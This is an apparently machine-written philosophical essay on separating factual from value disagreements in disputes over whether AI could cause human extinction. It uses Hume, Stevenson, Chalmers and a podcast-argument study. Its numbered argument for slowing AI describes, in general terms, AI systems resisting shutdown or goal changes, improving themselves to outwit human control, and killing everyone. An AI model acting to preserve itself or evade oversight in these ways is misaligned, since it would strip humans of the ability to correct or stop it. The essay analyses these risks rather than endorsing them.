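# Separating disagreement about values from disagreement about facts in disputes over AI and human extinction

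## Facts and values in disputes about AI and extinction

Disputes over how fast to develop artificial intelligence often concern the possibility that it could cause human extinction. Two people, Fiona and Victor, might both oppose a pause in AI development for different reasons. Fiona thinks AI will almost certainly not kill everyone, so she sees little danger for a pause to prevent. Victor thinks it might, but he gives no weight to the loss of later generations. He cares about the people alive today, who could die but could also gain a great deal from medicines that AI helps to find, and he thinks that, on balance, the gamble is worth taking for them.

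On a petition their signatures look the same. To change Fiona's mind, a supporter of the pause would need evidence about the world: that AI systems resist attempts to control them, say, or that their abilities are growing faster than the methods for keeping them safe. Fiona already agrees that the end of humanity would be terrible, and an hour on the worth of future generations would leave her where she was. Victor could sit through the evidence about control and nod at most of it. The supporter would have to give him a reason to care whether the species continues, and no measurement of an AI system will do that. (Evidence could still reach him by another road. If he came to think AI much more likely to kill the people now alive, he might decide the gamble was a bad one for them.)

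Fiona and the supporter have an empirical disagreement, which is a disagreement about what is the case, what causes what, or what will happen, including how likely an outcome is. Victor and the supporter have a value disagreement, which is a disagreement about how good or bad an outcome would be, or what ought to be done about it. A value disagreement would remain even if both sides agreed on all the facts.

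### From "is" to "ought"

The idea that facts alone cannot settle what we ought to do goes back to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. In Book III, Part I of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume remarked that writers on morality reason for a while about what is and is not the case, then shift without notice to what ought and ought not to be. He wrote that the "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", and that the writer must explain how it could follow from statements of such a different kind. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, states the claim in its familiar short form, that you can't deduce an "ought" from an "is".

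Here is an argument with the gap in it:

1. Advanced AI, developed at the present speed, has a substantial chance of causing human extinction.
2. A pause would lower that chance.
3. Therefore governments ought to impose a pause.

The first two lines are about how the world is or will be, and the third does not follow from them without a further premise, such as "extinction would be bad enough that lowering its chance is worth the losses a pause would cause". This is an evaluative premise, meaning a claim about what is good, bad, required or permitted. Victor can accept lines 1 and 2 and reject this premise without contradicting himself.

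Fiona's reasoning has the same gap, though it is easier to overlook. "AI almost certainly won't kill everyone, so there should be no pause" relies on an unstated judgement that the remaining chance is small enough to accept for the sake of what AI offers. Someone who shared her exact estimate could still want the pause if they thought extinction bad enough.

Facts still affect what people decide to do. Hume allowed that reason can influence conduct in two ways, by informing us that something exists which we would want or fear, and by showing us which causes lead to which effects. A man may want a fruit that looks delicious from a distance but tastes unpleasant, or he may choose the wrong way to get it. Both are mistakes of fact, and a man who discovers them will change what he does. If Fiona is wrong about AI, her mistake is of this kind. Hume went further and held that the wrongness of an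 act lies in the observer's feeling of disapproval. He wrote that if you examine a wilful murder from every side, you find only passions, motives, volitions and thoughts. A reader can reject that theory of morality and still accept the narrower logical point that a conclusion about what to do needs at least one premise about what is valuable or required.

### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

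Hume was writing about arguments. Charles L. Stevenson, a twentieth-century American philosopher, drew a related distinction for quarrels between people in *Facts and Values* (Stevenson, 1963), where he gave the word "disagreement" two senses. People disagree in belief when they hold incompatible beliefs and neither is content to leave the other's unchallenged, as when doctors differ over the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other opposes or favours less, and again neither will let the matter rest, as when two men plan to have dinner together and one wants to eat at a restaurant the other dislikes. Incompatible beliefs cannot both be true, but the two men can both be sincere and well informed even though no choice of restaurant will satisfy them both.

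A disagreement about people's attitudes can still be a disagreement in belief. In Stevenson's example, two people disagree about whether most voters will favour a proposed tax, though they may feel the same way about the tax themselves. People who argue over whether the public would support an AI pause are in the same position, and a decent survey would help resolve their disagreement.

Most moral arguments contain both sorts of disagreement. In Stevenson's main example, a union demands higher wages from a company. The two sides may disagree about the cost of living or about what the company can afford. They also disagree in attitude, since the union wants the raise and the company doesn't, and this determines which facts are worth bringing up. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call that irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change anyone's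 attitude to wages now. Similarly, Victor can accept the arithmetic behind an estimate of how many trillions of people might one day live and still find it irrelevant to anything he cares about.

Stevenson also observed that an argument usually stops once the parties' attitudes agree, even if their beliefs still differ. This is why allies can go for years without noticing what divides them. Fiona and Victor both want the pause defeated, so they have no occasion to compare reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* distinguishes the state of disagreement from the activity of disagreeing, and Fiona and Victor are in the state without engaging in the activity. Their alliance is less secure than it looks, because alarming results from a safety laboratory could quickly lead Fiona to leave it.

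Stevenson's "attitude" covers any disposition to be for or against something, so disagreement in attitude is broader than value disagreement as defined above. Fiona and the supporter have opposed attitudes to the pause. But attitudes often depend on beliefs (a child stops wanting to touch a live coal on learning that it burns), and if Fiona came to share the supporter's forecast, she would probably support the pause too. A value disagreement is whatever disagreement would remain once they agreed on the facts. Stevenson thought it at least logically possible for two people to share all their beliefs and still have opposed attitudes. He added that at the start of an argument we usually do not know whether agreement about the facts would bring agreement in attitude, which is a good reason to ask.

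Stevenson was an emotivist, who thought moral judgements express attitudes such as approval and disapproval. His distinction is also useful to people who reject that view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* illustrates the rival view with Jane, who thinks eating meat is wrong, and Eric, who denies it. They hold incompatible beliefs about a single claim, just as they might about the age of the Earth. On this rival view, either Victor or the supporter is mistaken about the worth of humanity's future, but better forecasts of AI could not correct that mistake.

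### Expected loss

The expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by how bad it would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk lists this product among the standard meanings of "risk" and notes that people commonly measure the severity of an accident by the number of deaths. Choosing that measure is a value judgement. If only deaths count, the loss from extinction is about eight billion lives. This leaves out the further loss, which is whatever is bad about humanity's absence beyond the suffering and deaths of the people alive when it ends.

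An example with invented figures shows how Fiona and Victor reach the same conclusion. The deaths of everyone now alive count as one unit of badness, and the supporter and Fiona both think the further loss is 99 times as bad.

| Person | Probability of extinction | Badness of extinction | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter of the pause | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Fiona | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 |
| Victor | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |

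Fiona and Victor each have an expected loss one hundredth of the supporter's, so the last column alone can't show how they differ. If Fiona adopted the supporter's probability, her expected loss would rise to 10. Victor already holds that probability, and even if he became certain that AI would kill everyone, his expected loss would rise only to 1, though he would surely then want the pause for the sake of the people alive. Whether any of these losses justifies a pause depends on what people would give up by pausing and how much of the risk the pause would remove.

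The number in the badness column depends partly on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that studies how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Its theories differ on, among other things, whether the absence of people who would have had good lives is a loss.

### Why separate them

Sorting disagreements this way is useful because people settle them by different means. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, point out that people can update forecasts as evidence accumulates and research can narrow disputes about causes, whereas disputes about values require reframing or negotiation. Nobody would survive to confirm a forecast of extinction, but such forecasts rest on nearer predictions that people can check, such as how quickly AI systems gain new abilities and whether particular safeguards withstand attack.

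People who disagree about values can argue, compromise or vote. Stevenson's union and company, for example, might agree to arbitration because each would prefer even an unfavourable ruling to a deadlock. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argues against the economist Lionel Robbins's view that "there is no room for argument" about values, and cites the economist Amartya Sen's work as a powerful case against it. Victor and the supporter can therefore keep talking after they discover that they differ over values, and can focus on those values.

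Koçak and her co-authors offer some evidence on how common people like Fiona and people like Victor are. They used language models to break down arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show. They then compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and found 7,526 pairs whose conclusions contradicted each other. For each pair, they looked for the root of the conflict, a point of difference that would not disappear if the two sides settled some other point. On average, claims about causes made up 40.1% of the roots, forecasts 25.7%, and values 11.1%.

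One of their pairs is the AI researchers Yann LeCun, who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether a world with many well-behaved AI systems could recover from a failure. LeCun disagrees with Yampolskiy in roughly the way Fiona disagrees with the supporter.

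These figures probably understate how many Victors there are. Speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, and the models had to fill them in by assuming that the speaker was coherent. Koçak and colleagues reply that this method recovers the unstated values, and that a separate project in which opposing experts worked together for months also traced their differences to causes and forecasts. That is a fair reply, but a podcast guest who does not care whether humanity survives has little reason to say so, and a model asked to complete his argument could easily supply the more usual opinion.

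A single dispute can also involve both kinds of disagreement. In the same study, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread and whether displaced workers will recover without government help, which research could in principle settle. They also disagree about whether the change is desirable on balance and whether something beneficial on average still calls for urgent action, and more employment data may not be enough to settle those questions.

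Facts and values cannot always be separated cleanly, because beliefs and attitudes influence each other. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives the example of drinkers who form convenient beliefs about a pub's closing time because they want one more beer. Fiona's low estimate may likewise be partly due to her hopes for the technology. A single word can also express both a belief and an attitude, as when someone calls an AI company "reckless", asserting that its conduct is dangerous and condemning it. Separating facts from values means holding one fixed while asking about the other, which does not require every sentence to be purely factual or purely evaluative.

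The first step is to define the outcome and label the premises, so that everyone is arguing about the same event. The second is to identify the value positions people hold about it. The third is to ask each person about probabilities and values separately, and to calculate which difference matters for the policy. The last is to check whether either set of answers has distorted the other and, if a value disagreement remains, to choose a policy that takes it into account.

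## Define the outcome and label each premise

Two people who argue about whether AI will "end humanity" may have different outcomes in mind. One may imagine a machine killing everybody within a week, while the other imagines people living comfortably two centuries from now in a world that machines run and no human can change. Unless they explain what they are imagining, each will think the other has the odds badly wrong. They need to agree on which outcome they mean before either gives a probability or says how bad it would be.

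### Which outcome

At least five outcomes go by that description.

| Outcome | Do people now alive die because of it? | Do humans remain? |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | Yes | No |
| People stop having children and the species dies out painlessly | No | No |
| Civilization collapses and never recovers | Probably many | Yes |
| Humans survive but permanently lose control of their future | Not necessarily | Yes |
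| AI successors replace humans | Depends on how it happens | No, or no longer in charge |

Human extinction means that no human is alive and none ever will be again. It could happen because everyone is killed or because everyone stops having children. A collapse that leaves survivors is not extinction, however many people die, unless the survivors later die out. Existential catastrophe is a broader category that includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse without recovery.

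AI successors are AI systems that would carry on a civilization after humans had died out or lost control. They can occur alongside the other outcomes. A system might kill everyone and then build cities, or kill everyone and then do nothing that anybody would find worthwhile. People who disagree about whether successors could make up for the loss of humans will rate those two futures very differently, so they should say which one they are discussing.

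The philosopher Émile Torres describes a scenario, which Torres considers unlikely, in which a superintelligent AI system persuades everyone that having children is wrong and the species dies out over 120 years. The scenario helps distinguish two things that are easily confused when extinction happens through a massacre. Torres calls the process "going extinct" and the state afterwards "being extinct". The difference is roughly the one between dying and being dead. Someone can dread a painful death and feel nothing about no longer existing, or can dread both.

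The process of going extinct covers everything that happens to the people alive at the time, including their pain, terror and lost years of life. A sudden, painless killing would still take those years from them, so a person can object to it strongly because of the process alone. Any loss beyond what happens to those people belongs to the state of being extinct. Torres sorts ethical views about extinction largely by whether, on each view, the state itself is bad, good or neither.

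This makes childlessness a good test question. Suppose the supporter of a pause asks Victor whether it would be bad if everyone freely chose to have no children and the last people died old and content. Victor would say no, or not very. The supporter thinks it would be one of the worst things that could happen. They agree about how likely AI is to kill everyone, so they could have discussed AI at length without discovering this disagreement about values.

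The words "old and content" matter, though, because the last generation might be lonely or have nobody to look after them. Torres also points out that people often comfort one another in bad times by saying it isn't the end of the world, and the last generation would not have that comfort. Somebody who objects to childlessness on those grounds is still objecting to the process.

"Human" needs to be defined as carefully as "extinction". The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and also for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Under these definitions, the right sort of machine could replace every living member of *Homo sapiens* without causing human extinction. So someone who wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and someone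 who would welcome the machines could both sign a statement against human extinction.

### When the dispute is about a word

The phrase "existential risk" causes a lot of this trouble. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that people on both sides of the debate used "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" without making clear whether they meant different things. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere and has criticised the focus on existential risk, switched between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who takes the danger very seriously, seems to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "existential risk" more broadly, to cover extinction, a permanent collapse of civilization and a dystopia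 from which humanity could never recover.

Swoboda and colleagues propose reserving "existential risk" mainly for the risk of extinction, since that is what most discussions of AI are about. This would help, but their own summary of the case for worrying still blurs the outcomes. It describes a scenario in which an AI system's goals clash with human interests, including our survival, and ends with humans finding it virtually impossible to regain control. Loss of control is the fourth outcome in the table. To get from there to extinction, the first outcome, the argument also has to explain why a system that no longer has to obey people would kill them.

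In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to tell whether a dispute is merely verbal, meaning that it arises wholly from the parties' disagreement about what an expression means. His best-known example comes from William James. A man walks quickly around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and a group of people argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if that means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Everybody agrees on where the man and the squirrel went, so once James distinguishes the two meanings, the group has nothing left to argue about.

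His test is to ban the disputed expression and have both parties restate their disagreement without it. If they find a sentence they still disagree about, and that disagreement was part of the original quarrel, the quarrel was about more than the word. If they can't find one, it was probably verbal. People who agree on what "planet" means will agree about whether Pluto is one, but they can agree on what "killed" means and still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy.

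Suppose Fiona tells a friend that AI poses no existential risk, and he says that it does. They agree to stop using the phrase. Both then say that AI is very unlikely to kill everyone. They might also both say that humans are quite likely to survive but permanently lose control of their future. In that case they never disagreed about what would happen. Fiona was using "existential risk" to mean extinction, and her friend was using it in Ord's broader sense. But if she thinks this loss of control is unlikely and he thinks it is likely, they have an empirical disagreement, which they had missed because they were arguing about the phrase.

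They could also agree on both probabilities and still disagree. Perhaps he thinks that humanity being kept comfortable by machines would be nearly as bad as extinction, while she thinks it sounds tolerable. That disagreement is about values, and each of them had assumed an answer to it when using the word "existential" without noticing.

Chalmers points out that the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a substantive dispute between another, depending on what else they agree about. So we can't call the argument over "existential risk" merely verbal in every case. He also allows that words sometimes matter a good deal. Whether people call an act "torture" affects their attitude to it, and a court may have to decide what a word means before it can decide whether someone broke the law. Fiona and her friend can drop the phrase "existential risk", but if a statute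 required companies to report "existential risks", the companies' lawyers would have good reason to dispute whether a permanent loss of control was one.

### The case for slowing AI in numbered premises

Once the outcome is defined, the next step is to write out the argument and label each premise by type. Koçak and colleagues, who studied podcast arguments, use five labels. A definitional premise gives the meaning or scope of a term. A factual premise is about what is or was the case, and a forecast is about what will be. A causal premise is that one thing produces, prevents or changes another. An evaluative premise is a value judgment, such as the one missing from the three-line argument for a pause.

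Disagreement over a factual premise, a forecast or a causal premise is empirical. Disagreement over an evaluative premise is about values, provided it would remain if the two sides agreed on the other premises. Chalmers's test applies to disagreement over a definition. The researchers also have a symbol for the step from what is the case to what is valuable or ought to be done, which Hume wanted writers to explain.

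A typical argument for slowing AI, with labels, goes like this:

1. Human extinction is the state in which no human being is alive and none will be again. (Definitional)
2. If development continues at its present pace, companies will build AI systems far more capable than people at planning, persuasion and research. (Forecast)
3. Nobody has a reliable way to give such systems the goals their makers intend. (Factual)
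4. Building them without a reliable way to set their goals would produce some whose goals conflict with human survival. (Causal)
5. People will fail to correct those systems or shut them down. (Forecast)
6. Such a system, left unchecked, would cause human extinction. (Causal)
7. The deaths of everyone alive would be terrible. (Evaluative)
8. Humanity's absence afterwards would be a further loss, and a far larger one. (Evaluative)
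9. Slowing development would give researchers time to learn how to set the systems' goals, and so would make extinction less likely. (Causal)
10. Slowing development would also delay new medicines and other benefits, and some people would die who could have been saved. (Causal)
11. Making extinction that much less likely is worth the cost of the delay. (Evaluative)
12. Therefore governments ought to slow the development of AI. (Conclusion)

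The usual support for lines 2 to 5, which Swoboda and colleagues lay out in steps, is entirely empirical. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. A system with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running and its goal unchanged, because it won't achieve the goal if someone switches it off or rewrites the goal. A system able to improve its own intelligence might do so repeatedly, until it could anticipate whatever people tried against it. Each of these claims could be wrong, and a person could investigate all of them without any view on whether extinction would be bad.

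Fiona accepts lines 7 and 8 but rejects the argument somewhere around line 4 or 5. Victor is willing to grant everything through line 7, but he rejects line 8 and therefore line 11. If the argument had covered the badness of extinction in a single line, "Human extinction would be terrible," Victor would have accepted it, because eight billion deaths are terrible, and the supporter would have looked for Victor's mistake among the forecasts. Separating how bad the process of extinction is from how bad the resulting state is reveals the disagreement.

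Someone who rejects line 8 can still support a slowdown because of the deaths in line 7 alone, so line 11 has to be separate from both. Line 11 is a comparison, and people's answers depend on how much they think a delay would improve safety. If someone says that a slowdown "isn't worth it" because companies in other countries would carry on regardless, they are really rejecting line 9, a causal claim. It helps to settle what a person thinks about lines 9 and 10 before asking about line 11.

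The wording of a premise can change its label. Line 5 is a forecast, but "A more intelligent system can get around any control that people place on it" would be a causal premise on the same subject. Researchers might learn something about that premise from experiments long before anyone could check the forecast. Some wordings also mix labels. People often call the systems in line 4 "misaligned with human values", but nobody can say whether that is true without first saying which values count. The phrase "goals that conflict with human survival" is less open to dispute because it doesn't depend on that choice.

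Arguments on the other side benefit from the same treatment. Swoboda and colleagues apply it to the complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from the harms AI is already doing. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to draft laws for AI that does not exist yet. The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

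They then divide the claim about investment into three premises. The first, that investment rose, is factual and correct. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, according to the 2024 AI Index Report. The second, that talk of existential risk caused the rise, is causal. They find no evidence for it and think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. The third, that more investment would draw attention away from present harms, is also causal, and it is doubtful because the investment might just as well pay for work on those harms.

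Even if all the premises were true, they would show only that talk about extinction is a distraction. A critic who wants less of that talk also needs an evaluative premise, that dealing with present harms matters more than any reduction in extinction risk the talk brings about. The supporter of a pause could agree that the talk is a distraction and still reject that premise.

### Labels on real arguments

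To label the arguments in the podcast episodes, which date from 2018 to 2026, Koçak and colleagues first had language models summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. DeepSeek and Claude then separately extracted the guests' conclusions and premises, including unstated premises that the arguments needed. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and produced the final one.

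This gave 1,943 conclusions, of which 87 were optimistic about existential risk and 106 were pessimistic. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, except where both came from the same speaker, gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 7,526 of these as contradictory, meaning that no one could hold both conclusions at once. They then labelled each clash of premises and separated the root clashes from those that would disappear if the root clashes were resolved.

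The argument between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy shows the procedure in detail. The models broke LeCun's case into fifteen premises. He forecasts that superintelligence will arrive gradually, so that engineers can add guardrails as they go, starting with a system about as smart as a cat. He compares this to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining designs over decades, without first finding a general principle of safety. He also argues that if some AI systems go rogue, people can use the good ones against them.

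Yampolskiy's case has eight premises. He compares permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual motion machine. Guaranteeing safety would mean writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it bug-free for a hundred years or more. The models supplied his unstated premise that nobody has ever kept complex software bug-free indefinitely. He also says that existential risks allow no second chance.

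The models found seven clashes between the two men and called three of them roots:

- Will AI's abilities grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (Forecast)
- Could many good AI systems make a catastrophic failure recoverable? (Causal)
- Does the history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies apply to a risk with no second chance? (Factual)

The claim that the other four clashes, including the one between the turbojet and perpetual motion machine analogies, depend on the forecast is doubtful. Yampolskiy could accept that superintelligence will arrive slowly and still think that nobody can keep software free of bugs for a century.

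The table below shows the distribution of roots across all the pairs on existential risk. The middle column gives each type's share of the premises, which would also be its share of the clashes if people were equally likely to clash over any premise.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of roots |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
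| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% |

The guests stated many facts and mostly did not disagree about them. Forecasts were much rarer but led to about a quarter of the root disagreements. Values accounted for a smaller share of the root disagreements than of the premises.

That last result is less secure than the others. If we count every clash, not just the roots, 16.05% were evaluative against an expected 16.55%, a difference well within the margin of error. Koçak and colleagues write that their conclusions hold either way, but their own figures don't support this for values. Values fall below the expected share only when the count excludes clashes that the models predicted would disappear.

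It makes sense to set those aside, since a clash that would disappear once people agreed on the facts is not a value disagreement. But the result then depends on the models' predictions of what two people would say after settling a question they may never have discussed with each other. On existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both matched the final verdict about what was a root in 72.5% of cases.

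People checked only the extraction of the arguments. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the arguments with the models' summaries, so they could not detect anything the summaries had left out. For the later stages, the evidence is that the models tended to agree with one another, which does not rule out shared errors. Two models found the same conflict 74.2% of the time, and when they did, they gave it the same label 84.6% of the time.

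The evaluative label also covers disputes that have nothing to do with the worth of humanity. When the researchers resolved a few irregular labels by hand, they counted disagreements about standards of evidence as evaluative. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks the arguments for existential risk are untestable speculation, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thinks they describe a specific and plausible course of events. In one comparison between the two men, a disagreement over whether the arguments are testable is labelled factual, while in another, a disagreement over whether they are falsifiable and coherent is labelled evaluative. Neither disagreement is about how bad extinction would be, so the share of roots that concern that question could be lower than 11.1%.

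It could also be higher because of whom and what the study compared. One interviewer chose the guests, many of them scientists and technology executives, and their disagreements may not resemble those of voters or legislators. The 7,526 pairs also come from fewer than 200 conclusions, each of which appears many times. The researchers' margins of error account for this repetition, but not for how the guests were selected.

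Values that speakers leave unsaid are also a problem, though Koçak and colleagues say their models recovered them. In support of this, the method finds value disagreements in other debates. On AI and human relationships, 29.6% of the roots were evaluative. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion app Replika, reports that 80% of conversations with it make users feel better at once. Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist, doesn't contest the figure but values human company more. The models labelled every clash between him and Kuyda as evaluative.

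But the models could recover a value only where an argument needed one, and none of the twenty-three premises in the LeCun and Yampolskiy pair is evaluative. Both men very likely do find extinction unacceptable, as the researchers say, but neither needed that judgement as a premise. Their conclusions are about whether people can manage the risks, not about what anyone ought to do. If they had been arguing over whether governments should slow AI down, each would have needed a premise like line 11.

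The study is therefore better evidence about why people disagree over the size of the risk than about why they disagree over policy. Victor and the supporter of the pause both give AI a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, so the models would probably have classed both as pessimists. Because the researchers paired pessimists only with optimists, they would not have compared these two people.

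## Why rejecting a value does not refute an argument

Suppose a supporter of a pause takes Victor through the numbered argument for slowing AI. At line 8, which claims that humanity's absence would be a further and far larger loss, Victor replies, "I don't care whether our species continues." He thinks this answers the argument, but he has only stated a fact about himself, which the supporter can accept without giving up any of the twelve lines.

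Fiona disputes an empirical premise of the argument, and Victor disputes an evaluative one. Someone else might accept all eleven premises but deny that the conclusion follows from them.

### Validity and soundness

Saying that the conclusion doesn't follow means that the argument is invalid. An argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid but unsound, because its premises are false.

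The argument for slowing AI is not quite valid as it stands. Line 11 is the claim that making extinction less likely outweighs the harm of the delay, and line 12 is the claim that governments ought to bring the delay about. Someone could accept line 11 and still think that governments have no right to restrict research, or that a less harmful policy would reduce the risk as much. A supporter can fix this by adding that governments ought to adopt a policy whose benefits outweigh its harms when they have the right to and no better policy is available, and that both conditions hold here.

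Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Evaluating Arguments* also writes out and marks the moral premise in an argument for transplanting a baby's organs, which is that we ought to benefit someone if we can do so without harming anyone else. A critic can then dispute that premise directly. When critics say a conclusion doesn't follow, they often turn out to be objecting to a premise like this one.

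Lines 2 to 6 also need repair, because they are worded as predictions of what will happen, while the supporter gives extinction only a 10% chance. If Fiona shows that people will probably manage to shut down a dangerous system, the supporter can agree and still worry that they might not. We should read those lines as claims that these events have a substantial chance of happening. Fiona then has to show that the chance is too small to justify a pause.

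Refuting a claim means showing that it is false. Refuting an argument means showing that it is invalid or that one of its premises is false. Rejecting a claim or an argument only means declining to accept it.

Ordinary English blurs the distinction between rejecting a claim and refuting it. The American Heritage Dictionary's entry for *refute* includes the sense "to deny the accuracy or truth of". In 2017, 58% of the dictionary's usage panel accepted a sentence in which a senator "categorically refuted" some charges but declined to go into details. Only 10% accepted "refute" in the sense of "repudiate", as when a court refutes the breakup of Microsoft. *Garner's Usage Tip of the Day* allows neither use and reserves the word for disproof beyond doubt. Hardly any argument about the future of AI could meet that standard, so "refute" here means giving good enough reasons to think something false.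 Victor has not refuted the argument in this sense because, like the senator, he has given no reasons.

### What Victor's reply leaves standing

Victor's remark has no bearing on the forecasts, because how he feels about the year 3000 doesn't affect whether companies will build systems that nobody can control.

It also leaves line 7 in place. Victor accepts a one-in-ten chance that everyone now alive will die, so he still has to defend his view that the gamble is worth taking for them, and his indifference to later generations doesn't help him do that.

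Victor's rejection of the value also doesn't refute the conditional claim that anyone who thinks humanity's absence would be a great loss, and who accepts the other premises, has reason to support a slowdown. He can consistently say, "If I cared about that, I'd sign your petition." That concession matters in politics because the supporter may be trying to persuade a legislature in which most members do care.

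Victor could make the stronger claim that there is no further loss. This contradicts line 8, which "I don't care about it" does not do. Denying line 8 doesn't refute it, but Victor can argue for the denial. He might say that a loss has to be a loss to somebody, and that people who never exist lose nothing. If that argument succeeds, line 8 is false and the supporter's argument is unsound, just as it would be if one of the forecasts were false.

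The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that finding a flaw in one argument for a conclusion is not enough to reject the conclusion. Even if one argument for slowing AI fails, governments might still have good reason to slow it for the sake of people already alive.

Victor is also right that simply asserting line 8 gives him no reason to act for the sake of later generations. The philosopher Bernard Williams went further, holding that reason can motivate a person only if it connects with some motivation the person already has, such as a desire (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)*, 1998). On this view, the supporter must find something Victor cares about and show how it bears on humanity's survival. Immanuel Kant thought that knowing an act to be right is enough to give a person a reason to do it, whatever the person wants. But a Kantian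 supporter would still have to show Victor that supporting the pause is right, and repeating line 8 doesn't do that.

### What it would take to refute a value

Whether anyone could refute line 8, or Victor's denial of it, depends partly on what kind of claim line 8 is. That question belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral judgements mean and whether they can be true.

A moral realist thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone feels about them. For a realist, refuting line 8 means showing that it is false, as with any other claim. Measurement can't show this, so the realist has to argue for it, usually from moral judgements that seem more secure than line 8.

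Expressivists such as Stevenson think that moral judgements express attitudes. Ayer defended an early, blunt version of this view in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He held that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states nothing beyond "You stole that money", and that "wrongly" works like a tone of horror. If he is right, line 8 is neither true nor false, so nobody can refute or establish it. And since a sound argument needs true premises, no argument with an evaluative premise would be sound, including Victor's argument for taking the gamble.

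That is hard to accept, and it also creates a problem for validity, which logicians define in terms of truth. The philosopher Peter Geach raised this problem, and later expressivists such as Simon Blackburn have tried to explain how people can still reason with the attitudes they express and call them true.

A relativist thinks that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a person or a society. On this view, refuting line 8 means showing that the relevant standards don't support it. If those standards are each person's attitudes, Victor's "I don't care" comes close to showing that line 8 is false for him. But it remains true for the supporter, so the two haven't contradicted each other.

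Many people find that implausible. The philosopher G. E. Moore objected to a similar theory, that moral statements report the speaker's feelings. On that theory, if one man calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice, each has truly reported his feelings, yet they seem to be disputing. Ayer also criticized the theory that "right" means "generally approved", because a person can say without self-contradiction that some generally approved actions are not right. In the same way, someone in a society that had stopped caring about its survival could say that everyone around her was mistaken.

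### Ayer's challenge and a realist reply

Ayer accepted that Moore's argument applied to his own theory, and replied that people never really dispute about values. When we argue with someone about an action, he wrote, we try to show that he has misunderstood the agent's motive, misjudged the effects or overlooked some special circumstance. We expect him to share our attitude once he has the facts right, and he usually does, because he has generally had much the same moral education. If he accepts every fact and still disagrees, we give up arguing and say that his moral sense is distorted. Ayer concluded that moral argument is possible only if the parties presuppose some system of values, and he challenged doubters to invent an argument about values that didn't reduce to one about logic or facts.

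Someone defending a value needs premises that the listener shares, but so does someone defending a factual claim. You can't convince a person who distrusts every telescope that distant galaxies exist, even though they do. The need for shared premises limits whom an argument can persuade, and a moral realist can admit this without conceding that there are no moral truths.

*Lewis and Cavell on ordinary language and academic philosophy* (Stone, 2018) discusses two philosophers who thought that a dispute could be rational without leading to agreement. David Lewis imagined a quarrel over whether any gods exist, between two people who have weighed every argument as carefully as they can. He said that neither need have made a mistake of method, but at least one of them has made a mistake of fact. Stanley Cavell denied that a rational moral argument must begin with premises everybody accepts and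 end in a conclusion everybody must accept. A realist can say, as Lewis did of the quarrel about gods, that Victor and the supporter might both reason faultlessly all their lives and one of them would still be wrong.

In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, the contemporary realist David Enoch uses a joke to test whether we treat a subject as depending on our own responses. A child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's disgusting. The joke works because whether spinach is disgusting depends only on how it tastes to people. But it isn't funny when someone says, "I'm glad I wasn't brought up a racist, because I'd have believed racism was fine, and it isn't." Enoch takes this to place morality among objective subjects such as astronomy.

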